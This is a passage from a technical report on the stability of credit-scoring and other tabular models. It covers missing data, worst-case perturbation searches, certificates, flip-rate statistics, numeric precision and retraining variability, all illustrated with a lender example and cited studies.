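| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.826 | 0.882 | 0.876 |
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.842 | 0.832 |
| Support vector machine | 0.165 | 0.399 | 0.457 |
| Neural network | 0.666 | 0.0003 | 0.029 |

Maurino suggests that mild damage may act as regularization and reduce overfitting. This is possible for flexible models but less convincing for logistic regression with 14 fields and about 23,000 training records, which has little room to overfit.

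A more likely explanation is that some models started out weak. The support vector machine, trained on clean data with default settings, missed most defaulters. Almost any change that made it label more people as defaulters could raise its F1, even if it got no better at telling risky borrowers from safe ones. Adjusting its threshold might have had the same effect.

Another problem is that the runs with duplicated rows seem to have differed in some other way too, perhaps in how the software prepared the data. Adding 30% duplicates raised the F1 of linear discriminant analysis from 0.826 to 0.963. This method depends on the averages and spread of the fields among defaulters and non-defaulters, and on how common default is. Copying rows at random should barely change any of these.

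Maurino reports no repeated runs or margins of error, and does not explain how the software filled the blanks. Every model did get worse, as expected, when the study swapped the labels of defaulters and non-defaulters. On the German credit and heart disease datasets, Arif Khan and colleagues also found that models trained on filled-in data sometimes beat those trained on the original data. They suspect that the filling replaced some values that were already wrong. A small benefit may therefore be real, but a lender should not damage its training data based on Maurino's figures without first repeating the comparison on several random splits, with a sensible threshold for each model.

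Because the test records were all complete, the study also leaves open what happens to an applicant with a blank.

### Repairs

The most direct fix is to ask for the missing value. The lender can first try a range of plausible values, and if they all lead to the same decision, it doesn't need to ask. For the approved applicant, the decision changes between 17 and 18 months, so the lender only needs to ask whether they have been in the job for at least 18 months. That is easier to answer than exactly when they started.

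If the lender has to decide without the value, it should store the inserted values with the model, so that the same ones are used in training and in later decisions. It should also have the software stop when a field is blank for the first time. A "was missing" field cannot help in that case, because it was zero for every past borrower and training could not estimate its weight.

Other repairs change the model. Bertsimas and colleagues let the weights of a linear model depend on which fields are present, so a lender's formula could rely more on income when the job field is blank. Their methods did about as well as ordinary imputation when data were missing at random, and improved accuracy by 6% when blanks depended strongly on the missing values. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) instead proposes training models to rely less on blank fields. It warns that a flexible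 model given zeros and "was missing" fields may predict well but depend on complicated combinations of the two, which makes its decisions hard to explain.

The most thorough fix is to hide fields during training, so that the model learns from incomplete records. In *zScore-N*, Girish G N, Sahoo and colleagues (2026) report how well this worked for a score that some lending services use to decide who can borrow. Their company, Zeru AI, scores cryptocurrency wallets rather than loan applicants, on a scale up to 1,000. The company's original formula treated uncollected values as zero, so a wallet with missing data looked inactive. One field was unrecorded for 65.2% of the wallets they studied.

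They trained a neural network to reproduce the formula's scores. In one version, they hid random fields during training, marked the missing fields in the network's input, and used the formula's score for the complete record as the target. They then deleted fields from other wallets and measured how far each method's scores were from the formula's scores for the complete records.

| Share of fields missing | Formula, blanks as zero | Ordinary network | Network trained with hidden fields |
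|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| 5% | 36.9 | 40.6 | 11.2 |
| 10% | 51.4 | 56.3 | 17.9 |
| 20% | 74.9 | 80.8 | 33.6 |
| 40% | 113.1 | 118.0 | 63.3 |

The figures are typical errors (root mean square), in points. Training with hidden fields cut the formula's error by about two thirds when 5% or 10% of fields were missing, and by almost half at 40%. The formula's errors were also mostly in one direction, and with 40% of fields missing, its scores were 57 points too low on average.

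The ordinary network did slightly worse than the formula, so a neural network alone did not solve the problem. The better network was trained with fields hidden and was also given information about which fields were missing. The comparison does not show how much each contributed.

The typical error on complete records got worse, rising from 0.9 to 8.0 points. That could matter for a lender with people close to its threshold. If 1,000 points stood for a probability of 1, the approved applicant's margin would be about five points, so errors of this size could flip the decision even when the record has no blanks.

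The study also measures success against the company's own formula, which may not accurately predict who repays a loan. It deleted values at random and independently across fields, so the results could be worse when a value's chance of being missing depends on the value itself, or when several fields tend to be blank together.

A lender could try the same approach with actual repayments as the target. It would copy the records of past borrowers and hide fields in the copies at the rates and in the combinations found in its system log. It would then add the "was missing" fields and train on the copies and the originals. Next, it should run the deletion test on the old and new models and count the flips among complete records separately. If the new model is noticeably worse on complete records, the lender could keep the old one for those and use the new one only when something is missing. A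 blank in an unimportant field would then move an applicant from the old model to the new one, so the deletion test has to cover that switch too.

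## Searching for the smallest change that reverses a decision

Testing randomly altered copies of a record shows how often typical errors flip a decision, but it can miss a harmful combination of errors that rarely occurs by chance. A worst-case test searches for the smallest allowed change that flips the decision. If the search succeeds, the tester has a specific record to show the lender. If it fails, a harmful change may still exist, and ruling that out requires a certificate, which is a proof that covers every allowed change.

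### Why random errors miss some flips

Suppose a model has 25 equally weighted fields, and an error moves each field's contribution to the score up or down by one unit with equal probability. Most of the errors cancel out, so the total shift has a standard deviation of 5 units. If a person's margin is 16 units, at least 21 of the 25 errors must be in the harmful direction to flip the decision. That happens in about one in 2,200 randomly altered copies of the record, so a tester who makes 100 copies will miss the flip about 96% of the time. A search that moves every field in the harmful direction finds the flip on the first try, because the total shift of 25 units exceeds the margin.

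The difference grows with the number of fields. With 100 fields, the largest possible shift is 100 units, but the standard deviation is only 10.

A random search can do as well as a targeted one, or better, though. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) compared several searches on boosted trees that detect card fraud. Random search, with 500 attempts per case, made the model miss between 20% and 80% of the altered frauds, depending on the budget. A greedy search, which tries every field at each step and keeps the most effective change, did better at nearly every budget. Two methods that needed less computation and went through the fields in random order beat random search only at the largest budget. A tester should therefore run a random search as well, and keep the smallest change from either search that reverses the decision.

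### When the worst case is the right question

Someone who misreports on purpose chooses which fields to change, so it doesn't matter how rarely a clerk would make the same change by mistake. An applicant with 12 months in the job and an otherwise identical record would be just above the lender's risk threshold, and could get the loan by writing 18 months instead.

The worst case also matters when an organisation must guarantee something to each person. If a welfare office promises that no family will lose its benefit because of one wrong answer, a single case breaks the promise, however rare such cases are.

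For ordinary errors, the worst case can greatly overstate the risk. Suppose the budget for the approved applicant is €50 of income and two months in the job. Neither error alone reverses the approval, but both together do, so the test classes the approval as unstable. According to the lender's error table, 5% of employees' records have a wrong income and 5% have a start date wrong by a month or two. If these errors are independent, only about one record in 1,600 has both errors in the harmful direction.

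Attack research also tends to study changes that turn refusals into approvals. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) attacks only the loans that a model correctly refuses, to see whether altered data can get them approved. A test for record errors has to look for approvals that become refusals too. It also needs different limits on which fields may change. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a fraudster can alter self-reported fields but not a credit agency's records. A test for record errors has to vary the agency's records as well, because they may include another person's late payment by mistake.

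### How the search works

The tester first decides which fields may change, in which direction and by how much. For logistic regression or a neural network, software can then compute the slope of the score with respect to each field. Three common methods use these slopes:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every permitted field by the full budget in the harmful direction, in a single step.
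- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It recalculates the slopes after each one and pulls any field that has exceeded the budget back to the limit.
- DeepFool has no fixed budget. It treats the boundary between the two decisions as flat, jumps to the nearest point on it and repeats this until the decision flips.

In logistic regression, increasing a given field always moves the score in the same direction. If the fields can change independently, FGSM finds the worst change within the budget, so PGD cannot improve on it.

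Slopes don't help with decision trees, because the score is flat between splits. But this also means the tester only has to try one value on each side of a split. For the lender's two-split tree, the values to try are 23 months and an income just under €2,000, so the smallest changes that reverse the decision are one month or slightly more than €500.

A model with hundreds of trees has too many combinations to try. Greedy search can get stuck when two changes only have an effect together. An evolutionary search starts with many altered copies of the record, keeps those that come closest to flipping the decision with small, valid changes, then combines and alters them to produce the next generation. For neural networks, Simonetto and colleagues combine a gradient attack of 10 steps with 100 generations of evolutionary search.

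To find the smallest change, the tester needs a way to compare changes in different fields. Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud experts and scored the size of each change, from 3 points for a different network connection to 49 for a completely new card. For record errors, a lender could base the scores on how often each error occurs. If each score is the negative logarithm of the error's probability, adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities of independent errors, so the lowest-scoring set of errors that reverses the decision is also the most likely one.

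### What happens when impossible records are excluded

TabularBench is the main benchmark for attacks on tables whose fields must obey rules. It covers more than 200 neural networks and five datasets, including 1.2 million loans from Lending Club, an American platform that connected borrowers with investors. The loan records have 28 fields, linked by nine rules. The table shows the accuracy of five types of network on these loans, with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which adds attacked records to the training data.

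| Network | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figures appear to count only loans a model should refuse, so a score of zero means the model approved all of them. With ordinary training, the five networks were about equally accurate before the attack, but only STG kept most of its accuracy under attack. Adversarial training helped the first two networks a lot and VIME a little, but STG and TabNet lost most or all of their accuracy even without an attack.

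Simonetto and colleagues count an attack as a failure if it produces an impossible record. For models with ordinary training, they found no relationship between resistance to attacks that ignore the rules for what records are possible and resistance to attacks that follow them. A tester therefore cannot use attacks that ignore the rules to predict how such a model will handle valid records.

The number of reversals a test finds also depends on when the tester applies the rules. Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network trained on Lending Club data and then discarded the impossible records, which left an average of 3.7 valid flips. When they built the rules into the search and limited it to fields a borrower could alter, the average rose to 2,832.3 with the same budget. Their test set contained about 26,800 loans, so the first method would have made the model look almost perfectly stable.

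For example, a search that changes each field separately might lower the applicant's income to €2,410 and leave the debt ratio at 20.0%. The model would refuse this record, but the filter would discard it, because debt payments of €500 are 20.7% of €2,410. If every flip the search found had this fault, the tester would report no valid flips. A search that recomputes the ratio would find valid flips, such as the refusal at €2,440.

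On a dataset of online payments, building the rules into the search produced more valid flips, but limiting the search to fields a fraudster controls produced fewer. A report should therefore state both the rules and the permitted fields. Zeng and colleagues also found that a simple defence, which pulls extreme values back towards the normal range, was unreliable.

If nobody has written down the rules for which values can occur together, software can look for them in the data. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes CaFA, an attack that first identifies combinations of values that should not occur. It then alters a record, checks it against these rules and repairs it if necessary. When testing for record errors, the tester should review the rules CaFA finds, because a combination may be possible even if it is absent from past data.

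Other recent studies examine whether an altered record would look suspicious. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) shows that FGSM can produce records that visibly depart from patterns in the real data. *TabAttackBench* (2025) compares attacks by their success and how noticeable their changes are. Noticeability matters more for fraud, where someone may spot an odd record, than for clerks' mistakes, which can be just as odd.

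Summary scores can also hide the worst case. The tool by Silva and colleagues reports one score based on all its attacks and another based only on the most effective ones. Weak attacks can raise the first score, so a tester who needs a worst-case result should use the second.

### Adversarial training in peer-to-peer lending

Niewzwaag and colleagues tested adversarial training for credit scoring. They used 396,030 Lending Club loans and trained a logistic regression model, a neural network and a transformer. The attacks could change only a borrower's income, debt-to-income ratio, credit card balance, share of available credit in use, loan purpose and postcode.

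The researchers perturbed records using FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and "salt-and-pepper" noise, which sets some numbers to their lowest or highest value and swaps some categories. For each type of model, they trained one version on unaltered records and five on a mixture of 80% unaltered and 20% perturbed records. Four versions each used one kind of perturbation, and the fifth used a mix. The table shows the AUC of each version of the transformer.

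| Training records | Unaltered test | FGSM or PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| With PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| With DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| With salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| With a mix | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

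Training with FGSM protected the transformer equally well against PGD but did not help against salt-and-pepper noise, and training with salt-and-pepper noise did not help against the gradient attacks. The mixed version was the most balanced, within 0.004 of the best result in every column.

The highest figures are misleading, however. An AUC of 0.980 under attack is better than the 0.905 on unaltered records, although an attack should make prediction harder. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift the fields by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. The attacks also seem to have altered only the records of people who later defaulted. Under DeepFool, the share of defaulters the ordinary transformer identified fell from 75.9% to 50.5%, while the share of good borrowers it identified stayed at 84.0%. If only defaulters' records contain the shift, the model can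 use it to identify them. It could then classify a good borrower as a defaulter because of a clerk's error that resembled the shift.

The salt-and-pepper results are closer to the approved applicant's situation, because this noise affected good borrowers too. The share of good borrowers that the ordinary transformer correctly classified fell from 84.0% to 80.8%. But replacing an income with the lowest or highest in the data is much cruder than most record errors.

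The gradient attacks could also make very large changes. FGSM and PGD could change each field by up to one tenth of its range. The highest income in the data before cleaning was about $8.7 million, so unless the cleaning removed such values, an attack could change an income by up to about $870,000, nearly 12 times the average income of about $74,000.

Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the study on a smaller dataset from Prosper, another lending platform. DeepFool lowered the ordinary neural network's AUC from 0.698 to 0.545, while salt-and-pepper noise lowered it only to 0.690. Training against FGSM again protected well against PGD, and vice versa, but protection transferred poorly between gradient attacks and noise. The mixed version of the network scored between 0.691 and 0.761 on every test, but training on a single gradient attack worked better against that attack.

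Adversarial training reduced the transformer's AUC on unaltered Lending Club records by at most 0.004. The loss was larger in the card fraud study by Melo and colleagues, where adversarial training lowered performance on unaltered transactions by between 4% and 7% but prevented a drop of about 30% under moderate attacks. A lender that tries adversarial training should use errors from its own error table and test the model on some kinds of error left out of training.

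### Certificates for small changes

A failed search does not prove that a decision is stable, because a better search might find a change that reverses it. A certificate proves stability by covering every change within the allowed limit.

A certificate for the lender's formula takes one calculation. Suppose income may be wrong by up to €30 and time in the job by up to one month. The worst record within these limits has an income of €2,470, a debt ratio of 20.2% and 23 months in the job. Its z is −1.396, still below the threshold of −1.386, so no error within these limits can flip the approval.

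For a single tree, the tester can list every leaf a record could reach within the budget. For a model with many trees, a quick method adds up the highest score each tree could contribute. If this total still leads to approval, the approval is certified.

The quick method can fail to certify a stable decision. Suppose the applicant's income is €2,500, with a budget of €100 in either direction. One tree adds 0.2 to z if income is below €2,450, another adds 0.2 if it is above €2,550, and the rest of the model always gives −1.65. Adding both trees' highest contributions to the rest gives −1.25, so there is no certificate. But no income is both below €2,450 and above €2,550, so the highest possible z is −1.45 and the approval is safe. The tester can prove this by checking the three income ranges separately. With many fields and hundreds of trees, there can be too many such regions to check.

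Neural networks have the same difficulty. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) gives an example of a tiny network whose two inputs can each vary between 0 and 2. Calculating the range of each part separately puts the output between −4 and 2, but the true maximum is 0, because the inputs that raise one part of the sum also lower another.

### Every possible value of a blank

A certificate can also cover a blank field in the applicant's record. If the number of months in the job is unknown, the tester calculates the decision for every value the field could have. For the approved applicant, 17 months or fewer lead to refusal and 18 or more lead to approval, so no certificate is possible for either decision. This remains true even if the lender's software always fills the blank with 36 and approves the loan, because the lender does not know whether the true value would also lead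 to approval.

Someone with the same debts who earned €2,800 a month would have a probability of default of 0.185 even with zero months in the job, so the lender could certify this approval without knowing the start date. An income of about €2,640 is enough to do this for someone with these debts and no late payments.

Other evidence can make a certificate possible by narrowing the range. If the approved applicant has an 18-month-old payslip from the same employer and has worked there ever since, every remaining value leads to approval. Certifying a refusal requires an upper limit on time in the job, because under this formula a long enough time would turn any refusal into an approval. For example, a 19-year-old who earned €2,200 and had the same debts would need at least 58 months in the job, and so would have had to start at 14 or 15. If the lender can rule that out, it can certify the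 refusal.

If several fields are blank, the tester has to consider their possible values together. In a linear formula with independent fields, checking the most and least favourable combinations is enough. In a model made of trees, the worst value may lie in the middle of the range, so checking only the two ends can miss it.

### Gaps in the training data

Blanks in past borrowers' records can affect a decision even when the new applicant's record is complete, because the lender might have trained a different model if it had known the missing values. Bian, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data*, study when a prediction stays the same no matter how the blanks in the training records are filled. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that counts how often each value occurs in each outcome group and treats the fields as independent within a group.

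Suppose a lender has data on 100 borrowers, of whom 80 repaid and 20 defaulted. The model uses only one field, which is either "employee" or "self-employed".

| Past borrowers | Recorded as employees | Job type blank | Possible number of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 50 | 10 | 50 to 60 |
| Defaulted | 8 | 4 | 8 to 12 |

There are 14 blanks, so there are 16,384 ways to fill them, but the tester only needs to check the extremes. The estimated risk for a new employee is highest, at 12 out of 62 or 19.4%, if all four defaulters with blanks were employees and none of the ten who repaid were. This is below the lender's threshold of 20%, so every way of filling the blanks leads to approval. One more blank among the defaulters would raise the highest estimate to 13 out of 63, or 20.6%, and there would be no certificate.

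With more fields, naive Bayes multiplies the proportions for each field, and the same argument applies. Bian and colleagues compare the lowest possible score for one outcome with the highest possible score for every other outcome. On ten datasets with 20% to 80% of values missing, their method was much faster than training on 100 random fillings. Random filling can also make a prediction look stable when it isn't, because the sample may miss a filling that changes the prediction.

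The shortcut works only for naive Bayes, and Bian and colleagues leave random forests and boosted trees to future work. For linear models, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Uncertain Data*, calculate a range that contains the predictions from every possible version of the training data. The range can be wider than necessary, so a prediction may be stable even if the method cannot certify it.

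Lorenz and colleagues extended such certificates to small neural networks. They used a survey of 714 adults over 50 to predict how often people visit a doctor. About 71 of these people were in the test set.

| Uncertainty in the training data | Predictions certified |
|---|---|
| Missing mental health answers could have any valid value | 98.6% |
| Missing answers in any field could have any valid value | 95.8% |
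| Reported mental health could be one level too good | 91.5% |

These percentages correspond to one, three and six people without a certificate. Lorenz and colleagues say that overly positive answers can change the prediction in the remaining 8.5% of cases. This claim is too strong. Their method also allows for some models that no version of the data would produce, so some of those six predictions may be stable.

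### The limits of certificates

A certified prediction can still be wrong. The survey model was right for only 56.3% of people even when Lorenz and colleagues treated the training data as accurate.

Certificates for training data are also slow to compute. Lorenz and colleagues mostly tested networks with two layers of 20 neurons each. On a simple artificial dataset, one pass through the training data took about 19 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for an earlier, less precise method. In a separate test, increasing the number of weights from 102 to 152 raised the time from 4.8 to 27.7 seconds. A lender with a large network and hundreds of thousands of past loans could not use this method in its current form.

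A certificate for training data covers errors in the new applicant's record only if the proof includes them. A certificate for the applicant's record covers only the fields and error sizes in its budget. If the credit agency added someone else's late payment to the approved applicant's file, the lender would refuse the loan, even though the certificate for errors of up to €30 and one month would still be valid.

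## Counting flips and reading the result

A test with 1,000 applicants and 100 altered copies of each record produces 100,000 decisions to compare with the decisions on the original records. The tester has to reduce them to a few figures that show how often decisions flip, in which direction, and whether the flips are spread across all applicants or concentrated in a small group.

### Measures for one person and for everyone

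Suppose the test covers n people, with K copies of each record. Write d_i and s_i for the decision and score on person i's original record, and d_ik and s_ik for the decision and score on copy k. Then

flip rate of person i: f_i = (number of copies where d_ik differs from d_i) / K

overall flip rate: F = (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_n) / n

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Person's flip rate | f_i | How often would such errors change this person's decision? |
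| Overall flip rate | Average of f_i over everyone | What share of all decisions would change? |
| Approvals lost | Average of f_i over people originally approved | How often do errors cost someone an approval? |
| Refusals reversed | Average of f_i over people originally refused | How often do errors gain someone an approval? |
| Average score change | Average size of s_ik − s_i | How far does the score usually move? |
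| Largest score change | Largest size of s_ik − s_i | How far did it move in the worst copy? |
| Share above δ | Number of people with f_i above δ, divided by n | How many people have an unreliable decision? |

A large score change can leave a decision the same while a small one flips it. If an error doubles an applicant's probability of default from 0.05 to 0.10, the lender still approves the loan, but a rise from 0.195 to 0.201 crosses the threshold and turns an approval into a rejection. Score changes are useful for comparing models because every copy contributes to them, not just the few that cross the threshold. The volatility measure of Prakash and colleagues gives large changes more weight.

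A report of a flip rate should also state how many of the copies contain an error. For the approved applicant, f_i is 34% if every copy has a wrong income, but 1.7%, or 20 times lower, if wrong incomes are as rare as in the lender's real records.

### How 21 flips can disappear

Suppose that 900 of the lender's 1,000 applicants are far from the threshold and flip 0.1% of the time, while the other 100 are close to it and flip 20% of the time. The overall flip rate is

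0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.1%

If every record is altered once, about 21 of the 1,000 decisions flip, a rate of 2.1%, and 20 of those flips are among the 100 people near the threshold. The overall rate would be the same if all 1,000 people had a 2.1% chance of a flip. The share of people whose chance of a flip is above δ distinguishes the two cases. With δ at 10%, that share is 10% in the first case and zero in the second.

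The number of approvals may hardly change. If half of the 100 people near the threshold were originally approved, about ten would lose their loans and about ten others would gain one. The two numbers will usually differ by chance, but the total would typically shift by only about four.

Accuracy can hide the flips for the same reason:

change in accuracy = (wrong decisions that become right − right decisions that become wrong) / n

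Near a threshold of 0.20, about 80% of borrowers would repay. If ten of them lose their approvals, about eight correct decisions become wrong and two wrong ones become correct. Reversing ten refusals has the opposite effect, so accuracy is unchanged overall. If all 20 flips were lost approvals, accuracy would fall by 1.2 percentage points. Errors can therefore change accuracy when they flip decisions in one direction, but not when flips in both directions cancel out. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, found similar cancelling when they changed the layout of records that language models read.

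### Why copies do not count as people

A tester who draws 300 applicants at random and makes 100 copies of each has 30,000 decisions, but they are not 30,000 independent pieces of evidence. All the copies of one record start from the same margin, so if one of them flips, others probably will too. The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of people:

standard error of F ≈ (standard deviation of the f_i) / √n

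In the invented case, the flip rates have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. With 300 people, the standard error is 0.35 points, so a result of 2.1% would have a 95% range of about 1.4% to 2.8%. Treating the copies as independent would give a range of 1.9% to 2.3%, which is about four times too narrow. Making 1,000 copies of each record instead of 100 would barely narrow the correct range, but testing 600 people would narrow it to about 1.6% to 2.6%.

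For measures without a simple formula, the tester can use the bootstrap. The tester draws people from the test at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all of each person's copies together, and recalculates the measure. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give the range. If a person has several records, those should stay together too. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) resampled patients instead of stays in their data on 19,938 hospital stays by 13,998 patients.

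A result of zero flips needs a range too. If 1% of all applicants would flip, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Zero flips among 300 people is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1%, and making more copies of the same 300 records does not change this. The upper limit on the true rate is roughly three divided by the number of people. If the sample includes only 30 self-employed applicants and none flips, the true rate for that group could still be about 10%.

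The number of copies matters more for judging individuals. With 100 copies, someone whose true flip rate is 0.1% has about a 10% chance of at least one flip. In the invented case, a tester who counted anyone with a flip as unstable would misclassify about 86 of the 900 stable applicants. Setting δ at 10% prevents almost all of these errors.

### Scoring the same record twice

Some decisions change even when nobody alters the record. The tester measures this baseline flip rate by scoring unaltered records again, in the same way and as often as the altered ones. If 2.1% of decisions flip with errors in the records and 0.4% flip without them, the errors account for flips in about 1.7% of decisions. This estimate is approximate because a random change can also undo a flip that an error caused. Zhang and colleagues call the baseline flip rate the re-send rate and compare their other results with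 it.

For a fixed formula or tree, the baseline should be zero. A higher baseline suggests that the software fills blanks at random, that someone has updated the model, or that the computer's arithmetic varies.

### Flips caused by arithmetic

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the same sum can come out slightly differently if a machine rounds more coarsely or adds the numbers in another order. Zhang and Chu measured how many decisions this changes by varying how the computer did the calculation while keeping the models, records and thresholds fixed. Their four tasks were predicting income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission. The table compares the results with those from 64-bit arithmetic, for a small language model that classified all the records.

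| Calculation | Decisions changed, out of 204,204 |
|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit arithmetic, on three graphics chips | 0 |
| TF32, which rounds numbers before multiplying them | 41 on one chip, 39 on another |
| BF16, a 16-bit format | 586 |
| FP8, an 8-bit format, in software for running models at scale | 3,654 |

The FP8 set-up also rounded the model's weights and used different software, so Zhang and Chu attribute its flips to the whole configuration, not to arithmetic alone. The set-up changed 1.8% of decisions, nearly as many as the record errors did in the invented case. A tester who scored the original records on one system and the altered copies on another could mistake these flips for effects of record errors.

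The TF32 flips were all close to the threshold, but which people were affected depended on the chip. Of the decisions that flipped on at least one of the two chips, only 38% flipped on both.

Simpler models were much less affected. When only the arithmetic varied, logistic regression and boosted trees changed no decisions, and a small neural network changed a few. Logistic regression did flip some decisions in configurations that also rounded its weights. Rounding as coarse as TF32's would move the approved applicant's z in the lender's formula by at most about 0.002, well below the margin of 0.034. Scores that add up small whole numbers are exactly the same in all but the coarsest formats, so proxy means tests based on points should avoid the problem.

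The hospital data also show how a fixed number of places hides flips. If each system selected the 10% of stays with the highest predicted risk, both would select the same total, roughly 2,000, but the FP8 version would replace 232 of the stays that the reference selected.

The precision of a model's arithmetic can also affect audit results. In strict 32-bit arithmetic, a larger language model classified 45% of people as employed and failed a test of equal treatment by sex. When run in FP8, it classified 54% as employed and passed. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the FP8 version again failed one of its two fairness measures, so they do not conclude that it was fairer. They recommend that the auditor choose the configurations before seeing any scores, because the organisation under audit could pick one that passes.

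They also recommend running every configuration at least twice, in separate processes. Even two runs can miss variation in the decisions, as with one set-up that returned identical decisions both times, then changed four in a third run.

### Flips from retraining

A lender that refits its model every year can reach a different decision about someone whose record hasn't changed. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, separate two causes. The new model may learn from different past cases, or it may learn from the same cases but start from different random numbers (a different "seed").

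They trained each type of model 100 times and calculated how often two of the resulting models disagreed about the same person:

disagreement for person i = (pairs of models with different decisions) / (all pairs of models)

On invented data with known risks, their logistic regression and their larger neural network were almost equally accurate. With 500 training records, their accuracy was 73.4% and 73.0%, and with 5,000 it was 74.1% for both. The table shows the disagreement for people whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, just below a threshold of about 53%.

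| What changed between trainings | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Training records, 500 of them | 30.4% | 39.8% |
| Training records, 5,000 of them | 10.4% | 15.5% |
| Seed only, 500 records | 0% | 6.2% |
| Seed only, 5,000 records | 0% | 6.9% |

More data helped when the training records changed, but not when only the seed did. The zeros for logistic regression come from a fitting method that always finds the same solution. When Miller and Blume fitted logistic regression with a randomised method on 5,000 records, 10.1% of pairs disagreed, more than for the network. How developers fit a model can therefore matter as much as the type of model.

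Miller and Blume's figures only loosely support their conclusion that, for flexible models, the seed alone can cause about as much instability as new training data. With 500 records, the network's predictions for the people in the table typically varied over a range of 14 percentage points when the seed changed and 49 points when the data did. With 5,000 records, the ranges were 9 and 15 points.

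They also studied deaths after heart attacks, with a threshold of 7%. The neural network's predictions varied most for patients at high risk, but those predictions were so far above the threshold that the patients' classification rarely changed. This kind of variation would matter little to a lender that only approves or refuses loans, but it would matter to one that also sets interest rates by risk.

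### When equally accurate models disagree

Two models can be equally accurate and still make mistakes about different people. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical diagnosis, explains that a higher error rate leaves more room for disagreement. With only two possible decisions, one of the models must be wrong whenever they disagree, so two models that are each 85% accurate can disagree about at most 30% of people. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies the point to lending, where an applicant may have grounds to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would approve the loan.

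Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a simple measure for each person, the conflict ratio:

conflict ratio = (number of models in the minority) / (number of models)

If 45 of 50 models approve someone and five refuse, the conflict ratio is 0.1, the label stability used in Shades-of-Null is 0.8, and Miller and Blume's disagreement is 0.18. Because the same split gives three different values, figures from different studies are not comparable until the tester converts them to the same measure. Frohnapfel and colleagues also report the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level, which corresponds to the share above δ.

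Their experiments suggest that a few hundred models are enough to find most conflicts, provided the models are also trained on different data. Varying only the settings and seeds of decision trees missed many conflicts that appeared when each tree was trained on a different random sample. On data about reoffending, at least one of 500 models disagreed with the rest for about 48% of people. With a complete list of more than two million qualifying trees, the figure was 52%.

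The result depends heavily on which models count as equally good. In the employment experiment, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted any model within ten percentage points of the best accuracy, 77.6%. Few lenders would treat a model with 68% accuracy as equally good, and a stricter limit would probably show less conflict. Dai and colleagues used a stricter limit to calculate flip rates, but they included sets of predictions that no ordinary training method could produce. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that disagreement in practice may be far milder than such worst-case analysis suggests, because the models' predictions often overlap.

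A conflict ratio of zero does not prove stability either, since the tester may not have trained a model that would disagree. Like label stability, it also does not show whether a decision would stay the same if the record contained an error.

A lender that retrains its model between two tests should score the original and altered records with both the old and new models. Comparing the two models on the original records shows the effect of retraining, and comparing the original and altered records within each model shows the effect of errors.

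### Averaging many models

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models so that their individual errors partly cancel. In *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), a study of insurance pricing, averaging models trained with different seeds improved the predictions of transformers more than 50 times as much as those of linear models, which hardly varied from seed to seed.

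*Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick, 2026) tests subbagging, which trains each model on a random part of the data and averages the results. When some training records were removed from home equity credit data and the models were retrained, an average of 4.1% of a decision tree's decisions changed, compared with 0.5% for the subbagged ensemble.

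Ensembles can also make a stable model less stable. When Edelhertz and colleagues removed one training record from a dataset on causes of death, 0.2% of a decision tree's answers changed, compared with 1.3% of the ensemble's. The ensemble's random sampling adds some noise. When they resampled the whole dataset instead, 31.7% of the tree's answers changed, compared with 12.5% of the ensemble's. A lender should therefore test an ensemble using changes about as large as those it expects in its data from one year to the next.

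The average can improve without much benefit to the person with the least stable decision. On an artificial dataset, subbagging cut average instability from 27.5% to 3.3%, but the highest instability for any one case fell only from 96% to 86%. For such cases, Edelhertz and colleagues also tried a rule that returns more than one answer when the leading ones are close. A lender could send an application to a member of staff when the rule returns both "approve" and "refuse".

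Their preferred measure counts a change from "approve" to "approve or refuse" as fully stable, because the two results overlap. By that standard, a system that always returned both answers would be fully stable. A lender should count cases referred for review separately, since an applicant who is waiting for a review does not yet have the loan.

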